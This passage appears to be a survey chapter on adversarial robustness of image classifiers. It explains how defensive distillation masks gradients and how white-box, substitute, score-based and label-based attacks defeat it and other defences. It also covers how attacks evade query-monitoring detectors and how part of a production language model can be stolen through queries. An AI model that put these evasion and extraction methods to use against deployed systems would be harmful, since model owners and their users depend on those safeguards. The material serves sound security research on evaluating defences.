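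*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) notes that the value of f still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask gradients again. However, the attack can easily handle a factor of 100.

The choice of objective also mattered on ordinary networks. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. Three of those based on softmax probabilities reached a random target in only 44% to 55% of attempts, while the logit difference always succeeded. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ close to a correctly classified image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight c on the loss that is large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Distillation made this existing problem worse by reducing the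 gradient to zero.

The attack keeps each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w. It starts from several random points near the image to avoid poor local minima. Afterwards it rounds the pixels to the 256 levels of a real image file and, if the rounded image no longer fools the network, adjusts them one by one.

The L0 and L∞ distances need different searches. For L0, the attack runs the L2 version, freezes the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeats until it can no longer reach the target. Unlike the saliency-map attack, it starts with all the pixels and removes those it does not need. For L∞, the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ, because penalising only the largest change makes the search oscillate between pixels with similar-sized changes. It lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

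However, attackers did not need a sophisticated search to break distillation. Carlini and Wagner report that Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 method, which otherwise fails on distilled networks, works if the attacker uses the logit objective or divides the logits by T.

### The robustness that remains

Carlini and Wagner ran all three versions on networks distilled at T = 100. Every attempt succeeded, with and without distillation. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example when the target is a random wrong class.

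| Distance | Dataset | Without distillation | With distillation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attempt as successful however large the change to the input. The distances, which measure the size of that change, are better evidence, and all six are larger with distillation. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value" and say the L∞ attack performs about equally well on both kinds of network. This reasonably describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%.

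Even so, the CIFAR-10 distances remain tiny. An L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image changes each one by about 0.011, or roughly 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 1.5 levels without distillation. Distillation makes the attack measurably harder by roughly doubling the change required, but a person looking at the image would be unlikely to notice either change.

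It is also unclear how much of the increase is real, because the attack may overshoot the true minimum slightly more on a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner report no repeated training runs, so the table does not show how much two networks trained the same way would differ.

Nearly all of the ninefold increase in robustness that Papernot and colleagues reported for MNIST came from their saliency-map attack working less well on the distilled network. With that attack, the estimated number of pixels needed to reach the easiest wrong class rose from about 12 without distillation to about 110 with it. With the stronger L0 attack, the estimate rises only from 8.5 to 10. The saliency-map attack therefore overestimated the number of pixels needed by a factor of at least 1.4 on the undefended network and at least 11 on the distilled one.

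Carlini and Wagner tested the role of temperature by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments. For their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, or practically none.

This is strong evidence that raising the temperature does not make an MNIST network more robust. It does not rule out a small benefit from distillation itself, because the networks at every temperature, including T = 1, had learned from soft labels. It also does not explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10, for which Carlini and Wagner give no comparable results by temperature.

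### The resistance to the fast gradient sign method

Dividing the logits by T should also have made the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, but Carlini and Wagner state without explanation that it did not. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's July 2016 report for this result, which does not mention dividing the logits.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, attacked networks distilled at temperature T = 50 on three image datasets of digits and letters. On two of the datasets, a simple untargeted gradient-based attack usually returned the original image unchanged because the gradient had rounded to zero. A targeted version of the attack, aimed at the next class in order, did fool the distilled networks. They also did no better than undefended networks, and often did worse, on adversarial examples made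 on other models.

Katzir and Elovici worked out why the target makes a difference. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the logit of class i is

∂L/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ − yᵢ

where Pᵢ is the network's probability for the class and yᵢ is 1 for the class in the label and 0 for the others. An untargeted attack uses the correct label. On a distilled network the correct class has a probability of almost exactly 1, so its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, and for every other class it is 0 − 0 = 0. A targeted attack puts the target in the label instead. The target's probability is almost 0, so its gradient is 0 − 1 = −1, which is as large as it can be.

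This does not fully explain the result, since Carlini and Wagner define the method with a target class, for which the gradient should not vanish. The cause may be how the loss was programmed. Computing it directly from the logits gives the gradient of −1, but computing the probabilities first and then taking their logarithm may lose that gradient, because the target's probability has already become zero. Neither later study repeated the test with divided logits, so that result remains unexplained. It matters little for the robustness of distillation, because stronger attacks succeed under the same L∞ distance.

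Katzir and Elovici draw two broader conclusions that go too far. They write that distillation can completely protect against untargeted attacks, but an attacker who wants any wrong label can run a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn. They also argue that blocking targeted attacks would require destroying the gradients that a network needs to learn. A defence can keep those gradients, though, as long as following them for the permitted distance does not lead to another class.

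### Extended defensive distillation

Papernot and McDaniel accepted in a 2017 paper that the original defence masks gradients, and in the same paper they proposed a new version. It still trains one network on the output of another, but it uses a temperature of T = 1 throughout instead of a high one. The second network learns how uncertain the first one is about each image, and it has an extra "outlier" class for suspicious inputs.

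To measure uncertainty, the developer runs each training image through the first network N times with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the neurons. The passes give slightly different logits, and their spread is

σ(x) = (1/N) Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

where zⱼᵐ is the logit for class j on pass m, and z̄ⱼ is its average over all the passes. The new label gives the outlier class a probability of α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ, where σₘₐₓ is the largest spread in the training set, and gives the rest to the correct class. (This α is a weight that the developer chooses and has nothing to do with the saliency map.) With α = 0.9, an image with half the maximum spread gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its correct class. An additional term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations.

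Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST with 20 passes. The defended network classified 97.28% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% as outliers. They then ran three attacks with read access. A fast gradient method fooled the undefended network in 90.8% of cases, the saliency-map attack in 92.2%, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's in 96.0%.

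The defended network correctly handled a large fraction of the first two attacks' examples with an L2 distance below 4, either restoring the right label or choosing "outlier". Above a distance of about 5, the changes began to alter the digit itself. The optimisation attack could still evade the defence when its confidence margin κ was between 2 and 2.5.

They also made adversarial examples on substitute networks, both defended and undefended, and found error rates similar to those from direct attacks. If the defence only hid its gradients, the examples from substitutes should have worked much better than direct attacks. They concluded that the new version was less likely to suffer from gradient masking, but described their evaluation as preliminary.

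This was a better evaluation than the original defence had received, but all three attacks predated the defence. Papernot and McDaniel describe only one adjustment, which was to exclude the outlier class from the possible targets. An adaptive attack could also steer away from that class.

No one appears to have published an independent test of the extended version. The closest evidence concerns Deep Neural Rejection, a different defence that also adds a class for suspicious inputs. Pintor and colleagues found that the attack in its original evaluation sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. When they increased the number of steps and changed the objective to avoid that class, the model's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 3%.

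## Attacks by outsiders who cannot read the model

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on defensive distillation need the network's logits and gradients. A company can withhold both by running the model on its own servers and returning only answers to customers' inputs. This does not necessarily make distillation secure, even though the attacker can no longer divide the logits by T or follow their gradients directly.

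Keeping a model secret gives it limited protection. An outsider can train a substitute model and transfer adversarial examples from it, estimate gradients from the scores the service returns, or trace the border between two classes using only the labels. These attacks need more queries, larger changes to the image, or both, than attacks by someone who can read the model.

Outsiders' attacks also help check other tests. Anyone who can read the weights can run every attack an outsider can, so an outsider should never do better. If an outsider succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack was a poor test, and the defence was probably masking gradients.

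### Training a substitute

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that return only a label. Papernot and McDaniel had introduced defensive distillation the year before. The attack works as follows.

1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task. It need not match the target's.
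3. Ask the target for the label of every image collected so far.
4. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one, then go back to step 3.

Step 5 uses the rule

x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x)

where F is the substitute, y is the target's label for x, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The rule spends queries in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, since the attacker most needs the target's labels there. Images of random noise did not work, and substitutes trained on them failed to learn. The collection doubles with each round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

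Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier for them without revealing its architecture or weights. Starting from 150 MNIST images, they built a substitute with 81.20% accuracy. The MetaMind classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with it. They then built a second substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was only 67.00% accurate, but the MetaMind classifier mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be a good classifier, as long as its class borders are in roughly the same places as the target's.

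Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples after only 800 queries each. Papernot and colleagues also reduced the number of queries in longer attacks by making new images from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. Against Amazon, this cut the queries from 6,400 to 2,000, while the success rate of attacks using a neural-network substitute fell only from 96.78% to 95.68%.

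These were real services, but the researchers had uploaded MNIST and trained the target models themselves. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that this Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Google's Cloud Vision, which comes pretrained on a large private dataset. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and is easy to fool. All the figures above are for the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3, nearly twice the average L∞ distance that Carlini and Wagner needed with read access.

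Some targets are harder to imitate than others. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every type of classifier it studied except decision trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for a model as large as GPT-3. That may overstate the difficulty for an attacker who only needs a substitute with similar decision boundaries near a few inputs, though the evidence that a crude substitute is enough comes from small images.

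### Substitutes against distillation

None of the services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed its gradients on the distilled network, but succeeded at every temperature when they computed them on a substitute. They had trained the substitute in the ordinary way on the distilled network's labels, so its gradients had not vanished. The attack worked better with access only to labels than with access to the weights, which is the sign of masking described above.

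The same test gave a different result for adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. The table shows how often the fast gradient sign method succeeded.

| Size of changes in training | Size of changes in attack | Made on the target itself | Made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
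| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training on small changes, the attack through the substitute did much better than the direct attack, so the training had partly masked the gradients. The substitute had little success after training on larger changes. This result shows that transfer can fail, but a single-step attack is too weak to show that the network was robust.

Carlini and Wagner tested transfer without any queries. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half the training data, and made adversarial examples on one to use against the other. They varied κ, the margin by which the target class must win on the first network. The success rate rose steadily with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. The examples also transferred to a distilled network, but success reached 100% only at κ = 40.

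A larger κ requires a larger change to the image, but Carlini and Wagner report no distances for this test. Their *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that, for a similar pair of ordinary networks, examples that transferred 98% of the time had an average L2 distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack. The examples that worked every time on the distilled network were probably further still from the original images. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests, changes above about 5 began to alter the digit itself, so some of these images may no longer have been clear examples of their original class. The transfer test shows that distillation doesn't block transfer, but not whether an outsider can fool a distilled network with a small change.

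### Estimating the gradient from scores

A service that returns probabilities gives away more than one that returns labels. The attacker can brighten one pixel slightly, darken it slightly, and compare the two answers. For a loss L that the attacker computes from the scores, the estimated gradient for pixel i is

ĝᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ changes only pixel i. The attacker then updates the image as if the gradient were exact:

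x ← x − η·ĝ

with a step size η.

In the earlier three-pixel example, the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 2x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.6, which is 0.3 for the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 gives a margin of 0.32, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.28. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by the 0.02 between the two pixel values gives 2, the correct gradient. Two queries per pixel, six in total, recover all three gradients.

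The attacker doesn't need the service to return logits, because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log Fᵢ(x) − log Fⱼ(x) = Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x)

*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses this identity to rewrite Carlini and Wagner's objective in terms of probabilities.

The main drawback is the number of queries. Estimating one full gradient at two queries per pixel value takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and over 500,000 for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. An attack needs many such steps. ZOO (zeroth order optimisation), a score-based attack that Liu and colleagues describe, saves queries by updating a few randomly chosen pixels at a time and by searching for a small perturbation that it then enlarges to fit the image.

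Distillation causes a problem for this method that it does not cause for substitutes. A distilled network's large logits make most probabilities round to exactly 1 or 0, so the two queries for a pixel return the same answer and the estimated gradient is zero. A service that rounds its scores to a few decimal places can cause the same problem on an ordinary network.

### The region-based and bypass attacks

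Liu and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they attacked distilled networks using only probabilities. Their loss started at infinity because it contained the logarithm of zero. They added a tiny constant to every probability, and at each step they added random noise to the image before computing the loss. They call this a region-based attack because it searches the area around an image instead of a single point. The noise probably helps by moving the image to places where the softmax is less saturated.

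On a network distilled at T = 5, the attack reached its target class in about 20% of attempts without noise and over 85% with the best amount of noise. It did much worse at T = 100, where the paper reports a success rate of about 35% in its text and 26.6% in a table.

Liu and colleagues propose a bypass attack on networks distilled at high temperatures. The attacker makes examples on a network distilled at a low temperature and transfers them to the high-temperature network. Examples made on the T = 5 network worked on the T = 100 network in 78.8% of attempts.

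| Network used to make the examples | Success at T = 5 | Success at T = 20 | Success at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 86.6% | 84.4% | 78.8% |
| T = 20 | 46.6% | 55.5% | 46.6% |
| T = 100 | 26.6% | 24.4% | 26.6% |

The success rate depends mostly on which network the attacker used to make the examples and hardly at all on which network they were used against. The figures fall from top to bottom, but they would fall sharply from left to right if a high temperature made a network more robust. This suggests that a high temperature only makes it harder to find examples using that network. The figures are rough, however, because they are all close to multiples of 1/90, so each may rest on as few as 90 attempts.

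Neither attack clearly shows what outsiders can do. Liu and colleagues concede that the bypass attack is not strictly black-box, because the attacker needs a second, weaker model. They suggest that an attacker could find one if a company offers several versions at different temperatures, or released an older version before raising the temperature. They also don't explain how the region-based attack gets the gradient of its loss. Estimating it from queries would take thousands of queries per step, and computing it by backpropagation would require the weights. If they used backpropagation, the attack shows what someone with read access can do while using only the final probabilities.

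### Following the border with labels alone

A label-based attack can't measure how close an image is to changing class, but it can find a point where the label changes. It starts with any image that already has a wrong label and runs a binary search along the straight line between that image and the original. Ten queries locate the point to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

From a point z on the border, the attacker tries B small random steps u₁, …, u_B and records φ = +1 when the label is wrong and −1 when it is right. The average

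v = (1/B) Σ φ(z + δ·u_b) · u_b

points roughly away from the correct class. The attacker moves to

z′ = z + ξ · v/‖v‖

and runs another binary search from z′ towards the original image. Here δ is the size of the trial steps and ξ the size of the move. HopSkipJumpAttack, a widely used label-based attack, works in essentially this way.

The three-pixel classifier shows how quickly this can help. Suppose the attacker starts from (0.6, 0.8, 0.9), which the classifier labels "dog". The line from there to the original image crosses the border at (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), an L2 distance of 0.42 from the original. Brightening each pixel in turn gives the labels "cat", "dog" and "cat", so v points along (−1, 1, −1). Moving 0.2 in that direction and running another binary search reduces the distance to 0.16. The smallest possible distance is 0.10.

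With 100 trial steps and ten queries for the binary search, one round takes about 110 queries, and 50 rounds take 5,500. The attacker has to repeat this for every image, whereas building a substitute takes a few hundred or a few thousand queries once, and the attacker can then use it to produce any number of examples.

Large logits don't protect a model that returns only labels, because their scale doesn't affect the labels. Without scores, the attacker can't measure small changes in the model's output, but also avoids the saturation that hindered the score-based attack on distilled models.

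### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

The most direct evidence on how an attacker's knowledge changes the verdict on a defence comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study. It covers ten detectors, which try to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. They tested them against three attackers:

- an attacker with zero knowledge attacks the unprotected classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists;
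- an attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and how to train one, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data;
- an attacker with perfect knowledge can also read the detector's weights.

These three levels describe how much the attacker knows about the detector. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the detector can read the unprotected classifier, so none of the three is an outsider who only sends queries.

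To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra class for "adversarial". If Z(x) are the classifier's logits and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm, the extra class gets the score

(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

If the top logit is positive, this score is higher than every other score exactly when D(x) is positive. The attacker can then run the usual attack on the combined function, and any resulting example that is assigned to an ordinary class has fooled both parts.

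The table gives results for three of the detectors on MNIST. Without a detector, a direct attack needed an average L2 distance of 2.05.

| Detector | Zero knowledge | Limited knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | Detector catches 98.5% of examples | 98% of attacks succeed, distance 5.3 | All attacks succeed, distance 2.26 |
| Check that hidden-layer outputs resemble those of the training data | Detector works | Attack succeeds, distance as with perfect knowledge | Attack succeeds, distance 3.81 |
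| Check that the output stays stable under dropout | Detector catches 75% | 90% of attacks succeed, or 98% at a distance of 4.23 | 98% of attacks succeed, distance 3.68 |

The extra-class defense stops working once the attacker knows what kind of detector is in place, even if the weights are hidden. Hiding the weights changes the attack's success rate by only two percentage points. It also raises the required distance from 2.26 to 5.3, which makes the attack more conspicuous. Nearly all of that increase comes from the difficulty of transfer, because examples for two undefended networks already needed a distance of 5.1, and the detector added only 4% to that.

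Dropout came closest to working. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the examples from the attacker with zero knowledge, and it raised the distance the attacker with perfect knowledge needed about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner explain that an attacker who can't predict which neurons will be off has to make an example that works on many versions of the network, which is almost the same task as making one that transfers to another network. They found that transferable examples on CIFAR-10 need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. Even so, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

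The dropout test also shows that a failed attack can make a detector look more robust than it is, even when the attacker has read access. Carlini and Wagner's first attack with perfect knowledge used the combined function above, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The detector's measure of uncertainty came from the softmax probabilities, which vary too widely in size for the search to work well. Carlini and Wagner then averaged their logit-based loss over many fixed dropout patterns, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

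Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than their inventors had believed even against the attacker with zero knowledge, mainly because the original tests had used weak attacks. One also relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always black in real images and slightly brighter in adversarial ones, and it found no difference between real and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

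### Evidence from malware detection

Most of these experiments use small images, where an attacker can change every pixel a little. In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested distillation on a classifier that runs a file in an emulator and looks for 50,000 signs of good or bad behaviour, each either present or absent. The data came from about 2.4 million files with distinct features.

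The simulated attacker could remove signs of malware, add signs of harmless software, or alternate between the two, making one change per round. Distillation at T = 10 reduced the attacker's success, but Stokes and colleagues concluded that it was "not that effective" on this dataset. A majority vote among several networks worked better, but it mainly slowed the attacker down.

The study compares changes ranked by their gradients with changes picked at random, and the gradients helped the attacker. It does not test secrecy, because this attacker can read the model. The defences were reasonably effective against the random changes, which gives some idea of what an outsider loses, although the random attacker still knew which features counted as signs of malware. The attack took its gradients from the classifier's output, and distillation can mask those gradients, so the defence's true benefit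 may be smaller than measured.

### Copying a model through its answers

A substitute only needs to share some of the target's decision boundaries. In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the target's behavior in general, or to recover the weights themselves. Unlike theft of the weight file, this uses only the answers to queries. Press reports often call training one model on another's outputs "distillation". This is close to the original compression technique, but it is not defensive distillation.

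Recovering exact weights from a large model is hard, but an attacker can partly recover the last layer of a language model. That layer multiplies a hidden vector of a few thousand numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one logit for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If the hidden vector has 2,048 entries, the logit vectors for all possible prompts lie in a space of at most 2,048 dimensions. An attacker who collects more than 2,048 logit vectors can count the dimensions they span and so learn the width of the hidden layer. The space they span also determines the matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

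Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. The earlier layers remained hidden, and without them an attacker can't compute how the output depends on the input, so this result falls well short of read access.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Score-based and label-based attacks send long series of nearly identical images, and a service can look for these series. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three kinds of monitor. One stores a compressed version of each account's queries and checks how similar they are. Another, Blacklight, doesn't depend on accounts. It slides a window across each image, computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each section, and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints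 match those of earlier queries. The third looks for runs of queries whose two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, since these queries lie close to a border between classes.

Monitoring can work well against attacks that are not designed to evade it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested several recent label-based attacks against Blacklight, which detected one of them 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper then adds randomness to its own attack, so that successive queries no longer share fingerprints, and reports that this version escapes detection. As with the ten detectors, the result depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence. The test does not show whether a monitor designed to handle this randomness could detect the attack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes an add-on defence against adaptive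 score-based attacks.

According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, monitors that check for similar queries may also flag harmless series of images from ordinary users, such as stills from a security camera. A looser threshold would avoid this but would allow attackers more queries. Checks on individual accounts are also weak because, as Papernot and colleagues pointed out in 2016, an attacker can spread the queries among several colluding users.

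Transfer attacks are even harder to detect by monitoring queries. An attacker who trains a substitute model on public data can do the whole search offline and send each finished image to the service once, so there is no series of similar queries to detect. However, the attacker usually has to accept a larger and more visible change to the image.

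## Which other defences hold up when the attacker can read the model

Defensive distillation is one of many defences that proved weaker than claimed. In two large re-evaluations, published in 2018 and 2020, researchers with read access to the model tested 22 others and reduced the claimed robustness of 20. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up. Certified defences such as randomized smoothing have also held up, because their claims rest on a mathematical proof rather than on the failure of past attacks.

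### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with read access. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its inventors had not intended as a defence. If a defence makes random choices, an attacker with read access knows their probabilities but not their outcomes.

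Seven of the nine had what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. It takes three forms:

- shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because one step of the computation has no useful derivative;
- stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices;
- vanishing or exploding gradients come from a very long chain of computations.

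Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a technique for attacking defences with shattered gradients. The attack runs the network as usual to get its output, but when computing the gradient, it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that has similar values. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it and return almost the same image. For these defences, the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

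Against a defence that transforms the image at random, the attack averages the gradient over n random transformations t₁, …, tₙ:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Ten draws per step were enough against a defence that switches off neurons at random.

| Defence | How it works | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
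| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image first | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images whose distances to their neighbours look unusual | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing | 9% |
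| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar one from a generative model | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples made on an earlier model | None found | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Six of the defences used CIFAR-10, two used the larger photographs in ImageNet, and Defense-GAN used MNIST. The distance budgets also differ, and the 15% for cascade training is for half the budget used for ordinary adversarial training. The figure for cascade training was already low when its inventors first reported it, because they had tested the defence against a strong attack.

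Thermometer encoding shows how a first evaluation could mislead. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.67 gives the same string, so the gradient is zero. The inventors knew that ordinary gradient attacks would not work, so they designed an attack for the encoded values. They used it both to train and to test the network, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 0.031 in L∞ distance.

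In the original paper's results, adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than the direct attack did, which was a sign that the direct attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump in the encoding with a ramp, which has a usable slope, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at 47%. Training the encoded network to resist a weak attack had not prepared it for a stronger one.

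The inventors of random resizing made a different mistake by testing only an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by sampling new patterns at each step of the attack, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten runs.

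### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps. The longer attack should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a gradient attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
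- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Distillation produced at least two of these results: attacks through a substitute network worked better than direct ones, and an unlimited attack failed. A later example appears on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The leaderboard also lists any lower accuracy recorded under a stronger attack. A 2021 defence based on differential equations kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding examples transferred from the network it was built on lowered this to 64.20%.

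These signs help identify bad tests, but a test without them may still be bad. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should design attacks for the specific defence they were testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below what its inventors had claimed. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

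Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for all defences. But they chose them before knowing which would fail, and they report every case. Their attacks needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests of these defences had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs it keeps and make the loss jump, so the gradient describes the loss only for changes that leave the same outputs in place. Combined with adversarial training, the defence reportedly kept 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ distance of 8/255 (about 0.031).

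The defence's inventors tested transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy. The inventors also ran gradient attacks, but for only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations per step, which smoothed out the jumps. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy was 0.16%, so the defence had removed the benefit of the adversarial training it was supposed to improve.

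This attack evaluates the network about two million times per image. Athalye and colleagues do not count this in the defence's favour, because a defence that only slows the attack does not make adversarial examples rarer or farther from the original images.

Another of the thirteen defences, a classifier based on generative models, did show warning signs. In its original evaluation, attacks failed on some MNIST images even though they could change each pixel by up to 0.5, enough to turn any image grey. Tramèr and colleagues then tried a few thousand random perturbations per image, and accuracy fell below 50% because the classifier's scores varied randomly. It misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until it made a mistake.

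A detector that looks for unusual reactions to noise gave no such warning. It compares the logits for an image with the logits for noisy copies of it, and rejects the image if they differ too much. This works against standard attacks because their examples tend to lie either very close to a class border or in a region of extreme confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image x_t from another class and looked for a perturbed image x′ with matching logits, by minimising

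‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

The detector caught between 10% and 17% of these examples, depending on its settings, although its inventors had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. When the attack also averaged this objective over random noise, the detector caught none. A standard attack would not have found this weakness however long it ran, because its objective does not favour examples that the detector classifies as normal.

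### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget ε allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label and δ is the change to the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the fast gradient sign method as a crude, one-step attempt to find the inner maximum and uses projected gradient descent as a better method. For each batch of training images, the developer runs this attack on the network with its current weights, then adjusts those weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly.

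The three-pixel classifier from earlier illustrates the inner maximum. It labelled the example image "cat" by a margin of 0.3, and the worst change within ε lowers this margin by 5ε, so the image is safe as long as ε is below 0.06. To withstand a larger ε, the developer has to find coefficients that give a larger margin relative to their total size. Rescaling the logits, as distillation did, leaves that ratio unchanged.

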